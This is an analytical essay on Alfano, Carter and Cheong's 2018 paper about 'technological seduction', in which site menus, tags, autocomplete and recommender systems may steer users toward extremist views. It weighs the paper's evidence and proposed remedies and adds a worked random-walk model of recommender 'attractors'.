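# Technological seduction and self-radicalization: the 2018 argument of Alfano, Carter and Cheong

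## The dispute over online radicalization and the authors' account of seduction

*Technological Seduction and Self-Radicalization* is a 2018 paper by the philosophers Mark Alfano and J. Adam Carter and the computer scientist Marc Cheong. It is about online self-radicalization, in which people come to hold extreme views through their own activity online, without anyone recruiting them in person. The authors argue that websites, search engines and recommender systems (software that selects and ranks what a user sees next) can draw users toward such views by presenting ideas as if the users already held them. They call this technological seduction.

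The paper appeared in the Journal of the American Philosophical Association. Carter and Alfano conceived it, according to the University of Glasgow's entry for the paper in the UK's 2021 research assessment. Carter wrote much of the first version, Alfano took the lead on the section about personalized suggestions, and Cheong joined to help with the data analysis. Alfano (2018) had already sketched the idea in a blog post that January with the same title, where he called it "the seduction model".

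The Philosopher's Annual, whose editors try to pick the ten best philosophy articles of each year, reprinted the paper in its volume for 2018. According to Daily Nous, in *Philosopher's Annual Selections* (2019), about 70 philosophers nominate articles and four editors make the final choice. That year the editors were one professor and three graduate students. The selection is a mark of esteem among philosophers, but it is not evidence that real users radicalize in the way the paper describes.

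### The internet or the user

The paper opens with violent cases. Dylann Roof murdered nine people at a church in Charleston in 2015, and prosecutors said that he had not adopted his beliefs through personal contact with white supremacists. Jose Pimentel began reading Al Qaeda websites in 2011 and went on to build pipe bombs. The authors then widen the category to people who marched at the 2017 "Unite the Right" rally in Charlottesville, and finally to Trump voters, whose radicalization they call less extreme but just as much in need of explanation. Including such different cases makes the thesis harder to test, because evidence that a news site shaped one person's vote would tell us little about how another person came to build a bomb.

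Many researchers agreed by 2018 that the internet helps people radicalize, but they disagreed about how. Alfano, Carter and Cheong pick out several explanations. Jerome Bjelopera, in a 2010 report for the US Congress, pointed to normalization, in which people voice views online that would meet with disapproval face to face, and the views start to seem ordinary. Silber and colleagues blamed echo chambers, in which people drawn to a radical ideology talk mostly to one another. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein stressed group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to grow more extreme as they talk. Others pointed to causes outside the internet, such as social alienation. The question was still open in 2017, when VOX-Pol's review of a decade of work, *Research Perspectives on Online Radicalisation*, included a long section headed "Communication Tool or Direct Facilitator?"

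Omotoyinbo (2014), in *Online Radicalisation*, blames the user. Omotoyinbo first considers the case against the internet, which lets people hide who they are, crosses every border, and is necessary for online radicalization to exist. But Omotoyinbo reasons that only something with a mind can be culpable, and the internet has none. Its only purposes are those attributed to it by the people who build, use and study it, and the people who built it wanted to share scientific and military research. To show that the user, or "Netizen", is to blame, Omotoyinbo appeals to John Stuart Mill's method of residues, which sets aside the causal connections already known and assigns what is left of the effect to the remaining candidate. Omotoyinbo concludes that the internet is a necessary factor and the user is the "sufficient and primary cause".

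Alfano, Carter and Cheong quote Omotoyinbo's verdict that the internet is a "guiltless accomplice". Omotoyinbo excuses the internet less than this phrase suggests, denying that it is a saint and recommending that content be filtered. Omotoyinbo also recommends teaching users better habits, and would put most of the effort there.

The argument conflates guilt with causation. A mindless thing such as an icy road cannot be guilty of a crash, but it can make one more likely. Most internet users never radicalize, so using the internet is hardly sufficient for radicalization in any ordinary sense.

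Against Omotoyinbo the authors set the political theorist Langdon Winner. Winner (1986), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, described two ways in which technical things can have political properties. Sometimes the design of a thing settles an issue for a community. Winner's example is a set of some two hundred low overpasses on Long Island, which the planner Robert Moses built, on his biographer's account, to keep buses off the parkways, and with them the poor and black New Yorkers who relied on public transit. In other cases a technology requires a particular arrangement of power, or at least fits strongly with one. Winner thinks the atom bomb demands a rigid chain of command whatever kind of state owns it. (The 2018 paper draws the line a little differently, and puts technologies that make certain human relations necessary under the first heading.)

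Winner also gives a less famous example that is closer to the web. University of California researchers developed a mechanical tomato harvester that only large farms could afford. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the machine had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. As far as Winner knew, nobody had accused its developers of plotting this outcome. Alfano, Carter and Cheong likewise want to say that a website's design can push people in a particular direction even when its designers had no such aim.

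Alfano, Carter and Cheong deny that self-radicalization has any single cause, and they call the way information travels online "one overlooked influence in some prominent cases". Just before that, though, they worry that the contemporary internet "reliably fosters" political attitudes that other systems of communication would not. They would need figures on users to support "reliably", and they give none, so their argument can support at most the more modest claim about some prominent cases.

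### Nudges and choice architecture

Alfano, Carter and Cheong draw on work on choice architecture to explain how a design can influence people who remain free to ignore it. Choice architecture is the way options are arranged and presented to the person choosing. A nudge is a feature of that arrangement that steers people toward one option without removing the others.

Their example is a supermarket, which has to put its goods somewhere. Shoppers are more likely to buy what is near the front, even if the staff stock the shelves at random, so a store can nudge its customers without meaning to. No arrangement is neutral, which is what Sunstein means by the inevitability of choice architecture. Lawmakers can use choice architecture for good, for instance by making stores move soda and cigarettes to the back. Companies can use it for their own benefit. When the authors were writing, for example,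 New York Times subscribers who wanted to cancel had to telephone during business hours.

Online, a reader makes a series of choices, going from a menu to a search box to a list of related stories. Each pick affects what comes up next, whereas a supermarket does not rearrange its shelves every time a customer puts something in the cart. Alfano, Carter and Cheong call such online journeys path-dependent, meaning that each step depends on the steps before it.

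Still, a nudge only explains why someone picks one item over another. A shopper who grabs a chocolate bar at the checkout does not usually revise her idea of who she is. Alfano, Carter and Cheong use seduction to explain extremism because they need a kind of steering that affects what people take themselves to believe.

### The four steps

The starting point is a remark by John Forrester in his 1990 book *The Seductions of Psychoanalysis*, that the first step in a seductive maneuver amounts to "I know what you're thinking". Alfano, Carter and Cheong build a sequence on it:

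1. The seducer conveys, "I know what you're thinking."
2. The other person accepts this: "Yes, you do."
3. The seducer moves from talk to action: "So let's do..."
4. The other person agrees and acts.

Seduction depends mostly on the opening move, in which the seducer claims authority by professing to understand the other person's mind better than that person does. This claim also creates closeness, since little is more personal than one's thoughts and feelings. And it blurs the line between describing a state of mind, commanding it and causing it. A man who is told that he is tired of being lied to may become tired of it because he heard the sentence and found that he could agree. Alfano, Carter and Cheong think people often learn their own minds this way, by accepting thoughts that others attribute to them.

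Alfano, Carter and Cheong take from Sarah Conly's 2004 article "Seduction, Rape, and Coercion" the point that seduction can "interfere with the reasoning process" and sometimes subvert it. They acknowledge that neither Forrester nor Conly defines seduction. They devised the four-step sequence themselves.

Alfano, Carter and Cheong distinguish seduction from assault, which overrides a person's will. Seduction, they write, "aims at, requires, even fetishizes consent", so the problem lies in how the person came to agree.

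Alfano, Carter and Cheong argue that technology can fill the functional role of a human seducer, either through categories that designers impose on all users (top-down seduction) or through suggestions computed from the user's own data or from the data of similar users (bottom-up seduction). A menu can do this without having a mind, so Omotoyinbo's main argument does not apply to their account.

If the account is right, it also explains why a seduced user can feel in control. Nobody has threatened or obstructed her. She agreed at each step and takes the thought behind each click to be her own, so she has no particular reason to look for an outside influence. Alfano, Carter and Cheong add that seduction is often "modally robust", meaning that the person would still accept the attribution and be committed to acting on it even if circumstances had been different in many ways.

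All of this is inference, because the authors collected data only about websites and search results. They did not interview users, follow them over time or ask them how free they felt. When they write that it "seems highly likely" that this process influenced some voters in the 2016 US election, they are applying the model to those voters without having measured anything about them.

The second step also has a more ordinary explanation. A person who responds "yes, that is what I think" may be correct. If someone already curious about the far right clicks on a far-right video, the software has correctly predicted an existing interest without seducing anyone. The two cases look the same from the outside, so telling them apart requires an example in which the attributed thought is clearly not the person's own.

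### Accepting a choice one did not make

Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden have created such situations in experiments on choice blindness, people's failure to notice that what they receive differs from what they chose. *Technologically scaffolded atypical cognition* (2020), by Alfano, Ebrahimi Fard, Carter and colleagues, cited three of these experiments as evidence that "telling someone what mental state they embody" can change preferences and even voting intentions.

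In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at once in 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%. Counting every later sign of detection raised the figure to at most 26%. In the remaining swaps, people explained a choice they had not made, and independent raters found these explanations as confident and detailed as those for real choices. Some people cited features that only the rejected face had.

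*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) moved from faces, where little is at stake, to moral opinions. The researchers stopped 160 people in a park and had them rate twelve statements on a nine-point scale from complete disagreement to complete agreement. A hidden paper slip then reversed the wording of some statements but left the ratings in place, so that a person who had wanted to forbid mass surveillance of email now appeared to want it permitted. The experimenter had each person read two reversed statements aloud and then asked "so you do agree that...?", in effect telling them "I know what you're thinking".

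Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one of the two reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with stronger opinions on a statement were more likely to notice the change, but about 31% of reversals went unnoticed even when the original rating was at one end of the scale.

The third experiment, reported in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, dealt with voting. Late in Sweden's 2010 general election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) asked 160 people about their voting intention and about twelve issues that divided the left and right coalitions. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly filled in a second answer sheet that favored the opposing side and stuck it over the first. The other 47 kept their real answers. Participants with altered sheets corrected only 22% of the false answers they discussed,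 and 92% of these participants endorsed a total score that contradicted their starting position.

Their voting intentions then moved an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale toward the false score, compared with less than 2 points in the control group. Ten percent switched sides, and 19% went from decided to undecided. The headline figure of 48% who were willing to consider changing coalition includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. Around half of the people the trick did not sway cited their ideological identity or how they had voted before.

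This makes the second step much more believable than it was without experimental evidence. People do sometimes adopt a view that someone else has given them and defend it with their own reasons. How far the effect extends to action is less clear. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), run in Argentina, found no change in voting intentions, and people were less confident in the altered answers even when they had not noticed the alteration. There is also no sign of a pull toward extremism. In *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), false feedback made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, "at least momentarily". The Lund experimenters revealed the trick at the end of each session in 2012 and 2013, so those two experiments cannot show whether the new opinions would have lasted. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in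 Political Attitudes* (2018), by Strandberg and colleagues, suggests that they can last for a while, since it still found shifts in people's attitudes one week after a choice-blindness manipulation.

My larger doubt would be about the comparison itself, since the Lund subjects received false reports of their own earlier choices.

Participants in the 2013 experiment saw a form that seemed to carry the marks they had made a few minutes before. To reject the view attributed to them, they had to suppose either that they had misread a question or marked the wrong end of the scale, or that the researcher was deceiving them. Those who corrected their answers gave the first kind of explanation, and only one participant suspected deception. A recommender system, by contrast, only puts a suggested video in a list, and a user can skip it without contradicting any evidence about herself.

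The experiments support the second step in cases where people have strong reason to believe they have already expressed the view. They do not show whether users take a suggestion as a statement about their own minds, which the seduction account depends on. Personalized suggestions are closer to the Lund setup than fixed menus are, because they at least draw on a record of what the user has done.

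## How site design and personalization steer a reader

### Menus and tags

Designers build top-down seduction into a site for all its users. Alfano and colleagues first illustrate it with a drop-down menu on The Daily Caller, a conservative American news site. When they looked at the site from the United Kingdom on 5 August 2017, moving the mouse over "The Issues" brought up three choices: defense, education and energy. Clicking on defense and then on the first story led to an article about an army howitzer with "covfefe", a typo from one of Donald Trump's tweets, stamped on its gun.

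Alfano, Carter and Cheong explain the menu's influence with a phrase from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, "what you see is all there is". People tend to judge from what is in front of them without asking what is missing. Someone who picks defense from a list of three has also accepted, without really deciding to, that these are the options. In their model, the menu takes the place of the seducer's opening line, "I know what you're thinking". The thought attributed to the reader is that these categories matter most, that one thing goes with another, or that one thing is a kind of another.

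This menu is weak evidence. "The Issues" stood next to seven other headings, including Politics, World and Business, so a reader had little reason to conclude that the world contained only three issues. She could just as well have taken the menu for a list of topics the site had pages on. Alfano, Carter and Cheong themselves say that it seduces "merely to simple-minded thinking".

Alfano, Carter and Cheong also compare the menus of news sites with the categories in Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*. Kant argued that the mind can experience objects only through certain basic concepts, which he grouped under quantity, quality, relation and modality. On their analogy, a news site gives its readers ready-made concepts for sorting the news. The right-wing site Breitbart had Big Government, Big Journalism, Big Hollywood, National Security, Tech and Sports. The Guardian had a longer list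 that included Culture, Environment and Economy. They call the analogy partial, because nobody can step outside Kant's categories, whereas anyone can open another website. They add that people tend to stick with defaults and so are liable to get stuck with a site's categories anyway. That may be true, but it is a claim about habit, and the comparison with Kant does not support it. Breitbart's readers must also already have a concept of government to make sense of its menu.

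Breitbart's tags are a more troubling case. In October 2017 the site had a "Black Crime" tag on six stories, all with sensational headlines, but no tag for "White Crime" or for crime by any other racial group. The tag links race and crime before the reader has opened an article, and the lack of a counterpart makes crime look like a trait of one race. This is a clear example of a prejudiced association built into a site's structure. But the tag covered only six stories, and Alfano, Carter and Cheong do not report how many readers saw it.

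### What the tag study found

To look beyond a single tag, Alfano and colleagues compared the tags on all the stories Breitbart published in 2016 with those on the Huffington Post, a liberal site, and The Two-Way, a news blog of the American public broadcaster NPR. They drew a network of the top 200 tags for Breitbart and for the Huffington Post, but only the top 100 for NPR, because its sample was about a tenth the size of the others. Each dot is a tag, and a line connects two tags that appear on the same story. Thicker lines connect tags that appear together more often. Larger dots have a higher PageRank, a measure of how central a tag is to the network, and colors mark groups of tags that tend to occur together.

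Alfano, Carter and Cheong found that the networks looked very different. By their account, Breitbart's most important news of 2016 was about Mexican cartels committing atrocities in Texas, Muslim immigrants terrorizing Europe and Barack Obama trying to take away people's guns. The other two outlets covered some of the same subjects in less threatening terms. They also covered stories that fit Breitbart's outlook less easily, such as right-wing attacks on LGBT people and technology companies' fight with law enforcement over privacy.

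The study is good evidence that the three outlets covered the world differently, although it gives no number for how far apart the networks are. It contains no data on readers. To link coverage to its effect on readers, the study relies on agenda-setting theory, according to which people learn how important a topic is from how much emphasis the news puts on it, and suggests that a reader of Breitbart's Texas section will "plausibly" come to associate Mexico with crime. That may be true, but someone who already made that association would also have been more likely to choose Breitbart. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to measure people's associations before they started reading the site and again some time later.

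### Suggested questions and suggested answers

In bottom-up seduction, according to Alfano, Carter and Cheong, a company such as Google can draw on the sites a person visits and how often, her searches, what she shares and likes, her physical location, and her email if she uses Google for it. It can also draw on the records of people who resemble her. The software can then base a guess on what she and people like her have thought, and on what those other people "went on to think".

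Alfano, Carter and Cheong distinguish two uses of this data. Predictive analytics suggests the question, as when autocomplete offers to finish a search, while prescriptive analytics selects the answers, as when a search engine ranks its results. A search for "cafe" brings up different places in Amsterdam and in Abuja, and hardly anyone minds this kind of personalization.

The argument for why this might be dangerous depends on a view of reasoning that Philipp Koralus and Salvador Mascarenhas proposed in 2013, in which people reason by raising questions and answering them. Koralus and Alfano later applied the idea to moral reasoning. Alfano and colleagues take from this work the premise that each question depends on the ones before it and on the answers the person accepted. If software supplies both the first question and its answer, the user contributes very little to the first round, and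 the second round builds on that start.

As it stands, the argument is too broad, because it would also apply to textbooks. A textbook supplies both questions and answers, but a student who works through one is still reasoning, because she can check whether each answer is correct. A search engine user can do the same, and she also chooses which suggestion to click. Alfano, Carter and Cheong grant that the process "may not bypass human cognition entirely" and claim instead that it can bypass critical reasoning.

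Alfano, Carter and Cheong's own examples point to a better version of their argument, in which a suggested question can carry an opinion that the user never examines. This is close to what they mean by seduction. On 10 June 2017, in the Netherlands, they typed "why are women" into Google, and the suggestions included "why are women so mean". Most of the posts that Google returned for this query had what they call a "strongly misogynistic flavor", and one theme was that feminism had corrupted women's natural impulses. A question that starts with "why" takes for granted whatever it asks about. A user who clicks on "why are women so mean" has gone along with the claim that women are mean before reading any answer, and the answers differ only in the reason they give.

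Alfano, Carter and Cheong think that nothing offline corresponds to online personalization. A town with one Protestant and one Catholic school structures its residents' choices from the top down, but no school bases its offer on each child's past. This contrast is too sharp, since a bookseller who knows her regulars recommends books in much the same way. Their claim that the internet removes friction is more convincing. A customer who finishes a book still has to decide to start the next one, whereas YouTube plays the next video automatically.

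### From "alt" to a white supremacist channel

The main example of bottom-up seduction comes from another search on 10 June 2017. Alfano, Carter and Cheong imagine that you are interested in alternative energy and type "alt" into Google. Autocomplete offers "alt right", the name of a far-right movement, and you click out of curiosity. The top result is an eleven-minute video by The Atlantic about Richard Spencer, a white nationalist and leading figure in that movement. You let YouTube play its next suggestion, an Al Jazeera interview with Spencer. The video after that, posted by a white supremacist account called Demography is Destiny, shows Spencer facing a hostile audience at Texas A&M University and celebrates his views.

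Alfano, Carter and Cheong ran the search, so the suggestions and videos are real, but the user is hypothetical. They suppose that this user "may" go on through the four steps of seduction, with propaganda supplying the call to action. They add that some participants in the Charlottesville rally seem to have taken precisely these steps, but the only source they cite for this is an online article about YouTube's recommendations and the far right.

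The example also fails to isolate personalization, because Alfano, Carter and Cheong report only one search. To test for it, they would have needed to type the same three letters at the same time and place from several accounts, such as a new one, one with a history of reading about solar panels and one with a history of watching far-right videos. If all three had received "alt right", the users' own histories would not explain the suggestion. That outcome is quite possible, since many people were searching for the alt-right in 2017 and a Google spokesperson told NPR that autocomplete depended on several factors, including "the popularity and freshness of search terms", according to *What Happened When Dylann Roof Asked Google For Information About Race?* (KPBS, 2017). The example still fits their definition of bottom-up seduction, which includes suggestions based on other users' data, but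 "I know what *you're* thinking" is a poor description of a suggestion that everyone receives.

The first two videos were journalism, and a person who watched them might well have come away disliking Spencer. All three were about Spencer, so a recommender that matched videos by topic alone could have produced this sequence. But the uploader changed along the way. This is still worrying, because a viewer who lets videos play automatically may not notice that she has gone from a report on white nationalism to an advertisement for it.

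### Dylann Roof's search

In a real case, the Charleston church murderer Dylann Roof traced his beliefs to a Google search. He wrote in his manifesto that he kept hearing about Trayvon Martin, the unarmed black teenager whom George Zimmerman shot dead in 2012, and read the Wikipedia article about him. This prompted him to search for "black on White crime", and he wrote that he had "never been the same since that day". He said the first site he came to belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group. Alabama Public Radio (2016) also reported that he told the FBI much the same after his arrest.

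The Southern Poverty Law Center, an advocacy group that monitors hate groups, partly blames Google's search engine. In *Dylann Roof murdered nine people because of a lie about 'black-on-white crime'* (2018), it repeats its staff member Heidi Beirich's statement that part of the answer is how Google's algorithm can shape "fragile minds".

By Roof's account, however, he supplied the search phrase himself. It already paired race with crime, as Breitbart's tag did. He could not explain to the FBI where it came from, saying only that "for some reason" the Wikipedia article made him type it. Autocomplete may have helped him form the phrase. When NPR's reporters typed "black on" into Google in December 2016 and January 2017, the top suggestion was "black on white crime." But nobody can find out what Roof saw, because no public archive keeps old suggestions or rankings, and court documents suggest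 only that he searched in about 2013.

NPR's top five search results included several white supremacist sites, though not the one Roof named. The psychologist Robert Epstein told the reporters that the top two results on a page get half of the clicks. If Roof saw a similar page, its ranking could have put propaganda in front of him without using any data about him, because white supremacists had written so much about the search phrase. His case therefore supports the claim that search results can supply harmful answers, but it gives much less support to the claim that personalization supplies the question as well.

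The search was also only a beginning. It took place roughly two years before the attack, and prosecutors wrote that Roof "self-radicalized" in the months before the attack, according to the Associated Press in *Dylann Roof 'self-radicalized' before church massacre, feds say* (2016). Later, according to the Fourth Circuit's opinion upholding his death sentence, *United States of America v. Dylann Storm Roof* (2021), he researched black churches in Charleston to choose a target, paid monthly for a website on a foreign server, and uploaded racist material to it hours before the shootings. By then he was hardly the "largely passive consumer" whom Alfano and colleagues expect these feedback loops to produce.

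### Attractors

Alfano, Carter and Cheong use dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time, to explain why someone who starts down such a path might not turn back. A dynamical system has a state and a law that determines how the state changes. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that the system tends toward from anywhere in the surrounding region, called its basin of attraction. They compare it to a star whose gravity draws in passing objects. A small push moves an object in the basin closer to the attractor, where the next push is bigger. A repeller drives nearby objects away. Attractors can be good or bad. Two old friends who prompt each other's memories, for example, are also in a feedback loop.

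On this account, a partisan news site is one attractor. As a reader gets used to its categories, she comes to trust the sources it presents as trustworthy and distrust the rest, so the people who might have changed her mind no longer reach her. She could avoid this by ignoring the news, but then she would be uninformed. She could read several outlets, but if they all depend on one another, they will only reinforce the same worldview. She could also look for stories through a search engine, but if her past searches and clicks lean one way, the suggestions may too, and she will have moved from one attractor to another. Alfano, Carter and Cheong conclude that it would take "a great deal of luck" for almost anyone to avoid both.

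That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the fact that most people who read news online do not become extremists. It is also hard to test, because Alfano, Carter and Cheong give no variables or equations. They do not settle whether the state of the system is the page someone is looking at or what she believes. The two can differ, since a person can spend hours on extremist pages out of horror or for her job.

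### A small example

An invented example makes the idea more precise. Suppose that every item a user can look at is neutral, borderline or extreme, and that she moves between them by chance. At each step:

- from a neutral item, she moves to a borderline one with probability 0.1
- from a borderline item, she moves to a neutral one with probability 0.3 and to an extreme one with probability 0.2
- from an extreme item, she moves to a borderline one with probability 0.1

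Otherwise she stays at the same kind of item. Mathematicians call this a random walk. In the long run, moves from neutral to borderline must balance moves back, so 0.1 times the neutral share equals 0.3 times the borderline share, and the neutral share is three times the borderline one. Likewise, 0.2 times the borderline share equals 0.1 times the extreme share, so the extreme share is twice the borderline one. Because the shares add up to 1, they are 1/2 neutral, 1/6 borderline and 1/3 extreme. The next case raises the chance of leaving an extreme item from 0.1 to 0.4 and changes nothing else.

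| Chance of leaving an extreme item | Neutral | Borderline | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 0.4 | 2/3 | 2/9 | 1/9 |

The extreme share falls from a third to a ninth, although extreme items are just as easy to reach as before. In the first version, a user at a borderline item is more likely to go back to neutral than on to extreme, but users still spend a third of their time on extreme items because they are slow to leave them. The shares also take a while to reach these long-run values. A user who starts at a neutral item has only about a 10% chance of being at an extreme one after five steps, the length of the random walks in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019).

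Users tend to stay on extreme items in this example, but everyone who reaches them eventually leaves, so they are not an attractor in Alfano, Carter and Cheong's sense. To be an attractor, they would have to become harder to leave the longer a user stays. Suppose the chance of leaving starts at 0.1 and halves with every further step a user spends on extreme items, as it might if a recommender kept adjusting to her history. Then about 81% of the users who arrive never leave. The paper's claim that people get stuck depends on a feedback effect of this kind, so testing it requires measuring whether the chance of leaving falls as a user's history grows.

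Computer scientists have built much larger models of the fixed kind. In *Rewiring What-to-Watch-Next Recommendations to Reduce Radicalization Pathways*, Fabbri, Wang and colleagues (2022) treat each video as a point with links to a fixed number of recommended videos. A user follows the links at random, and the probability of following each one depends on its place in the list. Every video is labeled neutral or harmful, and a harmful video's "segregation" is the expected number of steps from it to the first neutral one. If borderline items count as harmful in the invented example, the segregation of an extreme item is 20 steps, and it falls to 7.5 when the chance of leaving rises to 0.4.

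In one network of 31,524 videos with five recommendations each, Fabbri and colleagues found a maximum segregation of about 589 steps, and replacing ten links cut it by more than 40%. That maximum is for the worst video, and no real person clicks at random through 589 videos in a row, so it measures how the links are arranged and does not predict what viewers do. The result also depends on which items count as neutral. If borderline items in the invented example do, the 20 steps become 10. *Reducing Exposure to Harmful Content via Graph Rewiring* (2023) deals with this by giving each item a graded harm score and adding up a user's expected exposure. In both models the recommendations stay the same whatever the user has watched, so neither can show the narrowing that Alfano, Carter and Cheong's account depends on.

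PageRank, which sets the size of the dots in the tag networks, is also based on a random walk. Google's founders devised it to rank web pages. A walker follows links at random and occasionally jumps to a random page, which keeps her from getting stuck in one part of the web. A page's PageRank is the share of her time that she spends there in the long run. Without the jumps, the PageRanks in the invented example would be the shares in the table. In the tag networks, the walker moves from one tag to another that appears on the same story. A tag gets a large dot if many paths lead to it, especially from well-connected tags. A large dot for a tag about immigration would therefore mean that Breitbart's editors attached it to stories alongside many of their other main tags, not that many readers had clicked on it.

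## Who is responsible, and what the authors would change

Alfano, Carter and Cheong say that top-down seduction works through the agency of designers, "whether they know it or not", because somebody designed The Daily Caller's menu and somebody at Breitbart attached the "Black Crime" tag to six stories. They think bottom-up seduction can happen without anyone's agency except the user's. They stay neutral on whether software can be an agent. If it cannot, the user is the only agent in bottom-up seduction, and the blame falls on the user, as Omotoyinbo argued.

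Alfano, Carter and Cheong's own description of YouTube suggests a way to assign responsibility. They quote Jim McFadden, the technical lead for YouTube's recommendations, who said the company wanted to serve people even when they "didn't necessarily know what they wanted to look for". People at YouTube decided to build such a system, chose what it would maximize and kept it running, though none of them had to pick the video that followed Al Jazeera's interview with Richard Spencer. A carmaker that skimps on brakes is responsible for crashes it never planned, and a company can be responsible for its recommender in the same way.

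Alfano, Carter and Cheong grade designers' fault by their attitude toward seduction. Negligent designers have not thought about it and should change their designs once someone explains the problem. Reckless designers disregard the possibility that they are seducing users, and malicious ones, whom the computer scientist Joanna Bryson calls "evil programmers", intend to. Guidance is enough for negligent designers, but only regulation and enforcement will stop the others.

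This scheme fits a careless web designer better than a large platform. A platform's managers may know that their system sometimes promotes extremist videos, regret it, and keep the system because it makes money. They are not malicious, but whether they are reckless depends on what they knew and what a fix would have cost, which outsiders can rarely find out.

### Standards and fines

Designers cannot simply get rid of attractors, because some are good for people. Alfano, Carter and Cheong use cognitive systems engineering to tell good steering from bad. This field treats a user and a system as one unit and studies how well that unit serves the user's aims. Engineers have used it in hospitals to design displays for surgeons and diagnosticians. Someone reading the news wants accurate and relevant information without much trouble, so a menu is bad if it gets in the way of this.

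For designers who do not care, the authors turn first to standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Under ISO 9241-210, designers must understand the context of use, specify what users need, produce a design that meets those needs, and evaluate it with users and revise it. The authors think the "Black Crime" tag violates a related standard for websites, 9241-151, mainly because content under that standard should be appropriate to "the target group and tasks". They also suggest a new rule under which a neutral third party would survey potential users before a design is final.

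I doubt that these standards would rule out the tag. They require a design to suit its users, and Breitbart could reply that readers who want such stories find them quickly. The tag is objectionable because it encourages a prejudice, and the people it harms most are probably not Breitbart's readers.

There is a deeper problem too. If seduction changes what people want, a survey of regular readers will find them satisfied.

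Compliance with ISO standards is also voluntary, and the 2019 second edition of 9241-210 did not change that. The authors want governments to make compliance mandatory, and cite two laws as precedents for heavy penalties. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows fines of up to 4% of a company's annual global turnover or €20 million, whichever is greater, which for Alphabet or Facebook meant more than €1 billion. Germany's law on social media hate speech, new in 2018, allowed fines of up to €50 million. The authors hope that an updated GDPR might punish "negligent and malicious" designs that foster self-radicalization. That hope is hard to reconcile with their view that the negligent only need guidance.

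The German law was also a poor model because it made platforms take down illegal posts, but a series of legal videos can still radicalize someone. Germany replaced most of it in May 2024 to fit new EU rules.

### Slowing down the suggestions

For bottom-up seduction, Alfano, Carter and Cheong propose changes to the software. A search engine could ask people to reflect on their questions. After suggesting a few queries, it could stop until the user has gone through a "time out". It could also return more varied results after a few answers.

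The time-out would not have helped in the paper's "alt right" example, where the trouble started with the first suggestion and the videos then played automatically. It also would not have stopped Dylann Roof, who by his own account was radicalized after typing a single phrase. The authors admit that such measures might not have stopped the man behind the 2018 Toronto attack, another of their cases.

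More varied results could do more, at least if the software is what keeps people stuck. In the earlier invented example, the chance of leaving extreme items halved with each step, and most users who reached them never left. If the results became as varied as they were at the start after every third step, the chance of leaving would return to 0.1. The probability of staying through each set of three steps would then be 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975, or about 0.83, and everyone would eventually leave, after about 17 steps on average. This assumes that users click on the new results. If they ignore them because they have come to prefer extreme material, the change does nothing.

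The authors would also have software look for attractors, for example by flagging a very high ratio of incoming to outgoing links. Computer scientists, social scientists and humanists would then examine what it flagged. If they found hate speech or material liable to radicalize people, the company could remove it from search results or push it lower in feeds.

This ratio would miss the worst traps if it were applied to single videos. Suppose every video has five recommendations, as in the network that Fabbri and colleagues studied. The number of outgoing links is then always five, so the ratio depends only on how many other videos link to a given video. A hit song with links from 10,000 videos scores 2,000. Now suppose six extremist videos link only to one another, and ten links from outside lead to one of them. That one scores 3 and the others score 1, although a viewer who follows the recommendations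 will never leave the group. The method works much better if the software counts links for whole groups of videos, since ten links lead into this group and none lead out.

Some companies were already trying related measures when the paper appeared. When people searched for Islamic State material, YouTube showed them videos skeptical of the group, and Facebook put articles from independent sources below trending topics. For companies that mean well but lack the skills or money, Alfano, Carter and Cheong suggest a public repository of open-source algorithms, which taxpayers would fund and programmers would review. This might help a small news site, but it would do little about the largest recommenders, whose owners already have the skills.

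The last remedy is education. The philosopher Richard Heersmink wants people to practice intellectual virtues such as carefulness and humility when they search. His example is the question "What happened to the dinosaurs", for which Google once showed a creationist answer above the other results. A careful user would compare several sources and try different search terms.

This advice is sensible, but earlier in the paper the authors quote Alessandra Tanesini's warning that the people furthest from intellectual virtue are the least likely to pay attention. Seduced users are especially hard to reach because, on the authors' account, they think they are already following their own minds.

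### The division of duties in 2020

Two years later, Alfano and Carter, with new co-authors, published a study of YouTube's recommender that ended with a longer list of duties. They ask users to be vigilant and to switch off autoplay, so that users have to choose the next video. They also cite a finding that people who score higher on intellectual humility are less likely to accept fake news and conspiracy theories. This correlation does not show that teaching humility would protect anyone.

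Video makers share some of the responsibility and should not publish conspiracy theories to game the recommender. Academics may have an "imperfect duty" to help make videos that compete with conspiracy theories, which leaves them some freedom over when and how to do so. The authors have reservations about the depth of TED talks but much prefer them to the alternative.

Most of the paper's recommendations concern companies. YouTube should give up some profit, enforce its rules more strictly, pay for independent fact-checking, and stop making autoplay the default. It should also give outside researchers money, data and access to its developers. Governments should require this support by law, and schools should teach digital literacy from an early age.

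This answers the question of fault better than the 2018 paper did. Alfano and colleagues presume that YouTube, as a corporation, has no beliefs, but they address their demands to the "workers, managers, and owners" of technology companies, who do have beliefs. They also identify a motive, which is that YouTube and the video makers it pays earn more from advertisements the longer people watch. They call it "almost psychopathically greedy" to maximize viewing time without dealing with the side effects. People who have this incentive and know the side effects need more than guidance.

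### Is it manipulation?

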